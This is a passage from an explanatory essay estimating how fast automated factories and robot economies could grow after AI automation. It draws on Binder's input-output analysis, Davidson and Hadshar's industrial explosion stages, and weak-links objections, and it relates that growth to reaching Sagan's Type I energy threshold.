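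The growth of solar power is a larger and more relevant change. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports from IEA figures that the world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, 12 per cent more than it added in 2024. Capacity is what panels produce in full sun, and nights, clouds and low sun reduce their average output to a fraction of that. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours, or 68 gigawatts on average, which is more than the IEA's figure for the consumption of the world's data centres. Total solar output was nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours, an average of about 308 gigawatts.

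Solar output would have to double 15 times to supply 10^16 watts by itself. It grew by about 30 per cent in 2025, and at that rate the doublings would take 40 years. If instead the amount added each year grew by 12 per cent annually, as capacity additions did in 2025, reaching 10^16 watts would take about 85 years, even if no panels wore out. If the world kept adding the same amount every year, it would take more than 140,000 years.

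## How fast automated factories could copy themselves

Past growth rates come from economies that could build machines quickly but not workers. A new factory needs people to run it, and people take about twenty years to raise and train. Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes this point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost). Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no one to run them. If robots and AI systems could do the work, factories could produce their own workforce, and their owners would have a reason to put far more output into expansion.

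### Why labour matters more than software

Better software alone does not end the shortage of workers. If an AI system designs a more efficient motor, the number of people available to build motors stays the same, and the new motor may use less power than the old one.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, distinguishes automating research from automating production. In one standard model, technology improves in the long run at about a third of the rate of population growth, because ideas get harder to find and only a growing number of researchers can make up for that. If machines did all the research but people still did the production work, technology would improve at half the rate of population growth. There would also be a temporary burst of progress, which might produce the robots that automate everything else. The review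 also discusses more explosive cases, for example if the returns to software research stay as high as they have been.

Automating production has a much more reliable effect. In the simplest version, machines can do anything workers can:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and the machines only build more machines, their number grows by 50 per cent a year, however few people there are. If A rises, growth accelerates. Power use would rise with the number of machines.

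### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI systems direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and get moment-to-moment advice, while AI systems use the same data to reorganise the whole factory. They multiply three gains: about twofold from bringing workers closer to the standard of the best, threefold from running firms better, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. That makes twelve, which they round to about ten. In a forum version of the paper, they suggest this could happen within a few years.

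The threefold gain looks high because it compares the top firms with the average, and part of a top firm's lead comes from its location or the prices it can charge, which AI direction could not copy everywhere. Binder uses a much smaller gain in the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from a productivity gap of about 50 per cent between a factory at the 90th percentile and an average one, and assumes AI could close about a third of it. The two figures may not measure productivity in the same way, but using Binder's instead would reduce the total to a little under fivefold.

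Production also needs materials and energy, not just labour. A bricklayer who works twice as fast uses twice as many bricks, and making them takes twice as much fuel. Mines and power stations would have to expand before physical output could rise tenfold. A tenfold rise in energy use would raise humanity's Kardashev index from 0.73 to 0.83.

In the second stage, robots replace human manual labour, so machines can build more machines without people. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly the stock could double with today's physical technology, if AI systems controlled robots as well as people control their bodies.

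The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to a little under half the value of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much as that capital is worth. Reinvesting the output continuously would shorten that to about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar then make several rough adjustments. New factories take time to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but automated plants could run day and night. They also think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

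The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn about $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price is for a robot built in an existing factory, whose owner can spread the factory's cost over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, owners would have to recover that cost in one year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They give this method less weight than the first.

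The paper's main text gives the overall result as about a year, but the end of an appendix gives it as "a few years". The longer figure is probably safer. Both methods use today's prices, which would change greatly if the whole economy turned to making machines. The manufacturing figures also include food and medicines, which cannot become part of a new factory.

### Whether the doublings would get shorter

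If power use doubled every year, the nine doublings between today's level and Sagan's threshold would take nine years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry gains experience. They measure this effect by how many times production must double before the cost halves. In published studies, the figure is 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, about 3 for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. Their one figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

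Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of making robots doubles the growth rate of the robot population, and they expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the nine doublings would take a little over five years. They would take seven years if the growth rate doubled after every five, and two years if it doubled after every one.

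It is doubtful that falling production costs would let factories copy themselves faster. Much of the past fall in costs came from saving labour, which would already be almost free in a robot economy. Binder calculated how fast the US economy could have reproduced its physical capital at several dates since 1947 if labour had been free, and found that the rate has more than halved. Industry replaced workers with equipment, so it now needs more equipment for each unit of output.

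Firms would have different incentives once labour was free. Trammell and Korinek explain that firms would gain most from making capital more productive, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit its output. Learning might well speed up robot factories, but historical learning curves are a poor guide to how much.

### Nanotechnology and the speed of living things

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage begins when full-sized factories cannot get any faster. Smaller things are generally quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their volume and so can take in materials faster. An engineer commenting on the third part of Binder's series estimated that most industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size, though he noted that ovens and electric motors do not. He estimated that a miniature workshop that ran around the clock and copied itself would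 have a doubling time of about five weeks. Nanotechnology would extend this shrinking to the scale of molecules.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the top speed from how fast animals multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a convincing model for machines that have to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks.

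Flies and rats show that complicated objects with brains can copy themselves quickly, but they eat food that plants have already made, so their doubling times leave out most of the supply chain. A machine economy would have to double its mines and power stations as well. Algae are a fairer comparison in this respect because they capture their own sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But Binder points out in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that they can't generate electricity, hold a stable shape at large sizes or send energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could at some point switch from copying themselves to building larger machines, perhaps on instructions from AI systems, though nobody has built anything of the kind.

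Davidson and Hadshar also check whether learning could bring robots to such speeds before the Earth ran out of energy for them. They let the robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which they take as 10^16 watts, the same as Sagan's threshold. At 100 watts each, this would power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times the number built so far. Extending the learning curves over a billionfold increase gives, depending on the curve, doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second.

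The last of these is absurd, and the billionfold increase is possible only because there are so few humanoid robots today. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital might improve more slowly and so slow the robots' growth. If factories and power stations grew in line with energy use, they would expand only about 525-fold before reaching Sagan's threshold. The doubling time would then fall from a year to about six weeks if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, or to about three and a half months if it doubled after every five. Even if learning works as they describe, most of the rise to Type I would therefore happen with doubling times measured in months.

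Energy would also limit how fast nanotechnology could grow. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and conductors with much the same limits as ours, so Binder thinks their energy supply would take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds alone. These estimates cover only what physics might allow, and whether anyone could design the machines remains open.

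### What an input-output table records

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which Binder revised in May 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of the growth rate for full-sized factories. It relies on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aircraft manufacturing, for example, shows how much aluminium the industry buys for each dollar of aircraft it sells, and the column for aluminium shows how much electricity the smelters buy. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Together, the tables show what is needed to make almost everything in the economy.

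The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good accuracy for ordinary changes, but an economy devoted to building machines would differ much more from the one the tables describe.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady growth that such recipes allow when an economy reinvests all its output. An invented economy with only two industries, steel and machines, illustrates the method. In one year, a machine can either make five tonnes of steel or turn five tonnes of steel into a new machine. A tenth of the machines wear out each year.

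Suppose the economy has 1,000 machines, half in each industry. The first 500 make 2,500 tonnes of steel in a year, and the other 500 turn it into 500 new machines. A hundred of these replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 400, or 40 per cent. If new machines start work as soon as they are built, the stock doubles about every 1.7 years.

No other split allows faster steady growth. If 900 machines made steel, the remaining 100 could build only 100 new machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out. Steel would pile up, but the number of machines would not grow. Running every machine for twice as many hours would raise the growth rate from 40 to 90 per cent if the machines still lasted as many years, because the original split would then produce 1,000 new machines a year.

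For hundreds of industries, the same accounts fit into one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, the table A gives the materials used up (this A is unrelated to the one in the earlier equation), D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital that must be in place. The left side is everything the economy makes and the right side is everything it uses, with nothing left over for people to consume. One mix of industries can keep growing at the highest possible steady rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate. In the two-industry example it is 0.4.

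### How fast the American economy could copy itself

Binder applied this method to US tables for 2017, with 398 industries, and added two more to replace human labour. One makes robot bodies, each of which costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres, where a $425,000 server with eight AI chips does the thinking of about 130 full-time employees. The results below assume that factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance pauses. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.79 a year multiplies output by about 2.2 each year.

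| Case | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at the central cost | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Central cost, with mining and fuel needing twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| The same, with construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Central cost, all energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
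| Central cost, all energy from solar panels with batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

These growth rates assume that construction has risen from about 5 per cent of output today to 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. They describe steady growth after this shift, which would take several years. They also assume that people consume nothing.

Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of this economy's output in the central case. A tenfold increase in their cost cuts the growth rate by more than 40 per cent in a table in Binder's later article, although the article concludes that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly. The increase may also be more than tenfold, because his cost for computing depends on an estimate that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders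 of magnitude. But the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so a high initial cost might not last.

Worse ores would slow growth only slightly. Miners used copper ore with about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and use ore with about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need ore with about 0.15 per cent, and that mining it would take about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even a tenfold rise in the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. Iron and aluminium are far more abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

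These estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, whereas Sagan's threshold requires 525 times today's power. In rock with less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the metal is not in separate grains that a mill can sort out but inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The mining results are therefore good evidence about the first three or so doublings and much weaker evidence about the remaining six.

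Fuel is a more serious constraint. Binder calculates that a fourfold expansion would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last longer, since he puts the recoverable supply at more than 10,000 billion tonnes. But at roughly 25 gigajoules a tonne, 10,000 billion tonnes would supply a Type I civilisation's 10^16 watts for less than a year. Fossil fuels might power the early doublings, but the growth rates for solar and nuclear power apply to most of the increase. At those rates, going from 19 terawatts to Sagan's threshold would take 12 to 14 years, compared with about 8 at the central rate of 0.79.

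Construction time slows growth because materials sit unused in an unfinished factory while the rest of the economy keeps expanding. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The effective delay is about half the construction time, since materials arrive throughout construction, the last of them just before the factory opens. With an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

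Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the third part of the series, Binder uses a simple model with one industry:

g = a × e^(−gT)

Here a is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years. With a one-year delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at 1.0 a year grows at 0.57. If its machines become ten times more productive, a rises to 10, but the economy grows at only 1.75, about three times as fast as before. This is another reason to doubt Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that growth speeds up in proportion as robots get cheaper, because a proportional speed-up would also require builders to shorten the delays.

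### What the calculation assumes

Binder assumes that machines can do all the work in the industries that matter for growth, and that production technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. The second assumption makes the estimate more cautious, because the production methods of 2017 suit expensive human workers. They therefore include offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems, which a robot economy would not need. They also use equipment built to last for decades, whereas a robot economy would do better with cheaper equipment that wore out sooner.

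Binder's third part changes the recipes accordingly, and also borrows older American methods that needed more labour and less equipment. The growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Removing the things that only human workers need is the most reliable of these changes. The gain from older methods is less certain, because Binder has to match goods made in 1947 or 1963 with goods made in 2017, and can do so for only 97 of the 398 industries.

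Assuming full automation has the opposite effect, since any work that still needed people could slow growth. Binder argues that a small amount of such work would matter less than it seems, because workers replaced by machines could move into the remaining jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four of the nine doublings needed to reach Sagan's threshold.

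The tables are limited because they measure goods in dollars, at prices that would change completely in a robot economy. They also average many products together, so a shortage of one product, such as the most advanced chips, may not show up. Still, American industry does not seem to be a special case. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labour and today's working hours, and got similar results. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

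### How independent the estimates are

Binder says a doubling time of about a year is in line with several earlier estimates, including those of Davidson and Hadshar, Hanson, and Trammell and Korinek. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, which compares the value of factories with what they produce. Arnscheidt also did early work on Binder's project, and Davidson commented on it. The two estimates apply the same idea, one roughly and one in detail, and both use US government data on capital.

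Hanson reached his figure independently in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent once machines can replace human labour, so the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs and 5 per cent of output goes to human labour, it doubles every 27 months. Hanson assumes that new machines are available instantly and never wear out, which makes his estimate too fast.

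But Hanson's economy grows for a different reason from Binder's. In Hanson's model, the price of computers halves every two years, and after automation computers also do people's work, so labour gets cheaper too. If computer prices stopped falling, his formula would give growth of about 4.3 per cent a year, the same as before automation, because he assumes that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. Binder assumes that it does double output, and gets rapid growth with no further fall in prices. The two doubling times are close, but Hanson's model does not support the claim that factories could copy themselves every year if technology stopped improving.

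Trammell and Korinek leave open how many machines a machine can build in a year, and they do not measure a doubling time. They follow Hanson in how they treat natural resources. If 5 per cent of income goes to resources and the rest to machines, steady growth in their model is twenty times the rate at which technology improves. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year and double about every three and a half years. Growth could be faster until machines became plentiful relative to land and minerals.

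The economic argument in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* is also more about direction than speed. It relies on the loop that 80,000 Hours expects robots and AI systems to restore, in which a larger economy has more labour and more ideas. Epoch considers this strong evidence but warns that other bottlenecks may be limiting growth today. Carl Shulman, an influential researcher on advanced AI, has suggested that doublings every few months could be a conservative guess. His guess is based on the reproduction rates of living things, so it shares the weaknesses of the comparison with flies and rats.

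Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* examines past surges in production, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone manufacturing after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. The same acceleration in robot production would imply doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types and 5 to 8 months for four-legged ones. These figures agree well with Binder's, but a single booming industry can draw workers, metal and electricity from others, which is impossible when every industry has to double.

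The best evidence for annual doublings is therefore the data on how much capital industry needs, which Binder has analysed more thoroughly than anyone else. Grilo, a forum member who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but are very little help in judging how likely it is. Binder comes close to agreeing when he writes that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

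## What could delay the first doublings

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, foundries and machine works. Today's rich economies consist largely of shops, offices, hospitals and houses, and they make too few machines to start growing that fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published on the forum LessWrong, Binder estimates how long the United States would take to shift to a heavy-industrial economy if machines could do all the work from the first day. He finds that energy output would double in about four years and again in about two more.

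### From consumer goods to machines

Binder starts with a simple case. Investors build a fully automated sector beside the existing economy and give it a fixed share of national output every year. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes:

dM/dt = gM + sY

M is the value of the new sector's machines, g is the Von Neumann growth rate, Y is the output of the old economy, which stays constant, and s is the share of that output going to the new sector. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one. If c is the value of the machines needed to produce a dollar of output a year, this takes

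t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

The United States puts about 13 per cent of its output into buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that investment went to the automated sector, the economy would double in about five years. If the sector received only 0.1 per cent of output, or roughly $30 billion a year, doubling would take about twelve years. The difference is this small because the time depends on the logarithm of the share invested. One rich company could therefore start an industrial explosion even if most of the country took no part.

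The formula assumes that the economy could make a dollar's worth of lathes instead of a dollar's worth of haircuts. Binder's full model drops this assumption. It has 71 industries, none of which can produce more than its equipment allows, and an imaginary planner who decides where to install new equipment. People keep consuming as much as they do now. The best long-term plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end, whatever that product is. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by making a detour to join a motorway.

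The small size of the machine-making industries limits early growth. They supply about 1 per cent of American output, while the fastest-growing mix of industries requires 17 per cent, and much of what they make must first go into making more machines. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output does not speed up growth, because these industries can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is in use or, like houses, is of little help in building factories.

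The machinery and metals industries double within months once resources start to flow towards them, because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to grow, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. This could slow a rise up the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use.

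| Case | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Robots and computing at the central cost, today's operating hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| The same, with factories running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, half of output saved, half-year construction lag | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The last row is the most realistic. It assumes a one-year lag and only 30 per cent of output saved, and the first doubling takes 6.7 years. All these times are counted from the day when mature robots can do everything. A real economy would still be learning to use them then, which could delay the first doubling. But it might also have begun building more machine works years earlier, as AI took over one job after another.

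Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would eventually double every 20 months. If the world followed the last row of the table and then doubled at that pace, it would reach Sagan's threshold a little over 18 years after full automation. Applying an American model to the world is questionable, though China, which already invests about two-fifths of its output, might make the transition sooner.

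### Work that machines cannot do

Many economists doubt that full automation will come soon. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to "weak links", the tasks that limit output however well the other tasks are done.

Suppose a building job takes an hour of planning and two hours of bricklaying. If software makes the planning instantaneous, the crew can finish one and a half times as many jobs. Better software can't raise that figure, because the bricklaying still takes two hours. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for what happens when machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes:

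gain in output = (1 / (1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here f is the share of costs that went on the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. The building job corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 0.9 per cent if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3. Thinking work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it would add 18 per cent at the same σ. That gain rises to 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75.

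The history of computing fits this picture. In an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person nevertheless kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it had since 1870. In another version of the argument, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

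Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

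The simulations are weak evidence against an industrial explosion because people in them invest 20 per cent of output every year, whereas Binder's explosion depends on people reinvesting much more. The historical measurements are also sensitive to the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti derived by using ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks firms had automated. When they halve that rate, the amount by which machines have improved faster than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

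Binder's main reply is that displaced workers could do the remaining tasks, so production could grow twentyfold even if people still had to do one task in twenty. For the same case, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain at their preferred σ, because it keeps the output of the remaining task fixed. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks that must be done in fixed proportions. If machines take over 19 of the tasks and the five people on the last one carry on as before, output does not rise. It can rise twentyfold if the other 95 workers join them. With the same movement of workers and a σ of 0.3, it could rise about 72-fold.

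Binder's twentyfold figure is therefore cautious if people can change jobs, but much too high if they can't. Many office workers could learn to carry and fit parts within months, but training a high-voltage electrician takes years. Growth would also have to continue well beyond twentyfold to reach Sagan's threshold. By then, under a fixed recipe, people could do at most 1/525 of the original work.

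Which tasks are hard to automate matters as much as how many. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on comforting patients with dementia, running kindergartens, negotiating delicate deals, playing professional sport and rewiring renovated buildings. Only the rewiring is much like the work of building power stations. If people kept the other jobs, measured GDP might grow slowly, because those services would take up a growing share of spending, while the output of steel and electricity soared. The weak-links argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow growth in income than slow growth in power use.

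### Robots in 2026

The jobs that matter most for energy are in factories, in mines and on building sites. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would double in about eight years.

The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base, though estimates of their number vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese trade alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers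 alone. A Chinese industry report cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts China's shipments above 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built about 18,000 walking humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

In Binder's model, the United States has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. If the world makes about 50,000 in 2026, output would have to more than triple every year to reach 5 million by 2030. Recent growth has been faster, but growing from thousands to tens of thousands is far easier than from hundreds of thousands to millions. The United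 States, which installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025 according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), also starts well behind China.

Shipment figures do not measure how much useful work the robots do. According to the industry report, humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. A day later, however, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) described manufacturers putting them to work on "trial factory lines". At the same Beijing conference, exhibitors had humanoids sorting smartphones on a conveyor belt and inspecting power equipment. Binder's own examples from August 2026 are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than installing a turbine.

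Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough and that control is the missing part. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. A mechanical arm can therefore do skilled work with a competent operator, and he expects an AI that can do every remote job to be competent enough.

In a podcast discussion, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, suggested why AI might be late to master manual skills. People differ enormously at chess but little at assembling flat-pack furniture, probably because human hands and eyes have been refined over a very long period of evolution. The skills that almost everyone has may therefore be the hardest to reproduce. AI has become far more capable since they spoke, but its best results are still in mathematics and software, as one would expect from their argument.

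### Chips and power stations

Robots need chips, and the most advanced chips come from an unusually complex supply chain. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. Several readers of Binder's series suspected that doubling chip production every year would be harder than doubling anything else.

Replying on the forum as djbinder, Binder said that chips would be a small part of the economy's capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by expanding more. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

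On his central figures, each robot does the work of four people and an eight-chip server does the thinking of 130, so 20 million robots would need about 600,000 servers, or 5 million AI chips. The industry could already supply that many. If matching a human brain took a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, the robots would need 500 million chips, and the supply chain could hold up growth for years. The objection therefore depends mostly on how efficient the first capable AI systems are.

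Construction is easier to judge from experience. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is close to the best anyone has managed for a large plant, and power stations often take far longer. Japan built the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years, finishing in 1996. The third reactor at Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia, took ten years, from 2013 to 2023, and its main contractor went bankrupt during construction. Solar farms are much quicker to build.

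Long construction times slow growth less than one might expect, because builders can work on any number of power stations at once. Binder's nuclear-powered economy grows at 0.50 a year without delays. By his formula for delays, the growth rate would fall to 0.28 if every building and machine took four years to build, since a four-year project ties up materials for two years on average. The economy would then double about every two and a half years, and nine doublings would take 22 years. If everything took as long as the Vogtle nuclear plant, the economy would double every 3.6 years, and nine doublings would take 33 years. Both figures overstate the delay, since most equipment takes much less time to build than a reactor.

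### How quickly people would adopt the machines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventions change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include power stations and heavy industry.

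Some recent evidence supports this view. *AI Timelines* is a 2023 dialogue between three forecasters, Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the discussion beneath it, which continued for years, one contributor had dismissed the argument that people would avoid unreliable AI, but took it more seriously when assistants that could shop and book flights failed to appear on time. Evidence from software points against it. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, although those companies are the most likely to adopt AI early.

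Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because an employer could explain the job to them. A stronger argument for fast adoption comes from his simple model, in which an automated sector that starts with 0.1 per cent of national output overtakes the old economy in about twelve years, even if no existing firm changes anything. The owners of old factories were slow to electrify, but a company building a new automated factory has nothing to rebuild, although it would still need land, permits and a grid connection.

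He also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when forecasting the date of an industrial explosion, but it does not support the claim that Type I would follow soon after a singularity, because slow adoption would add those years to the time between the two.

### Experiments and the difficulty of inventions

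Growth faster than Binder's would require new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. But research involves waiting for physical processes, such as a crystal growing or a test engine wearing out, which could slow this progress.

Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. If AI systems think a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over four years. Fitting a century of progress into four years requires a 25-fold speed-up, which is impossible if more than 4 per cent of the original time was spent on waits that nobody could shorten. AI systems could run many experiments at once, choose them better and replace some with simulations. This would shorten the waits, but nobody knows by how much.

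Economic models reflect the same uncertainty. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several in which the research steps that are hardest to improve limit the rest. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Erdil illustrates the bottleneck argument with mathematics, which he calls one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks. AI has since made major progress in mathematics, so his claim is now being tested.

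Slow experiments would not lengthen the doublings in Binder's calculation, because he assumes no new technology once growth has begun. But he does assume that somebody has already finished the research needed to create capable robots, so slow experiments could delay the start of the industrial explosion.

For anything more exotic, much depends on how hard the particular invention is. Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that forecasters have thought hard about how able AI will be and hardly at all about this. Its proposed method has three steps:

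1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Epoch suggests setting a lower bound on what superintelligence could do, in response to the objection that it is too strange to model. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems probably couldn't, people can debate which extra abilities would make the difference.

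Epoch argues that people can foresee technology, citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Arthur C. Clarke. In 1903, Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch admits that it picked successes. Both men also showed that something was possible without working out how long it would take. The third step requires an estimate of that time, which is probably the hardest part.

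### A thousandfold in twenty years

The participants in *AI Timelines* also estimated when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy as it did then. That is ten doublings, one more than Sagan's threshold requires. Kokotajlo's median answer was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. Part of the gap came from their views on AI. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs in 4 years, while Cotra's was 13 years and Erdil's was 40.

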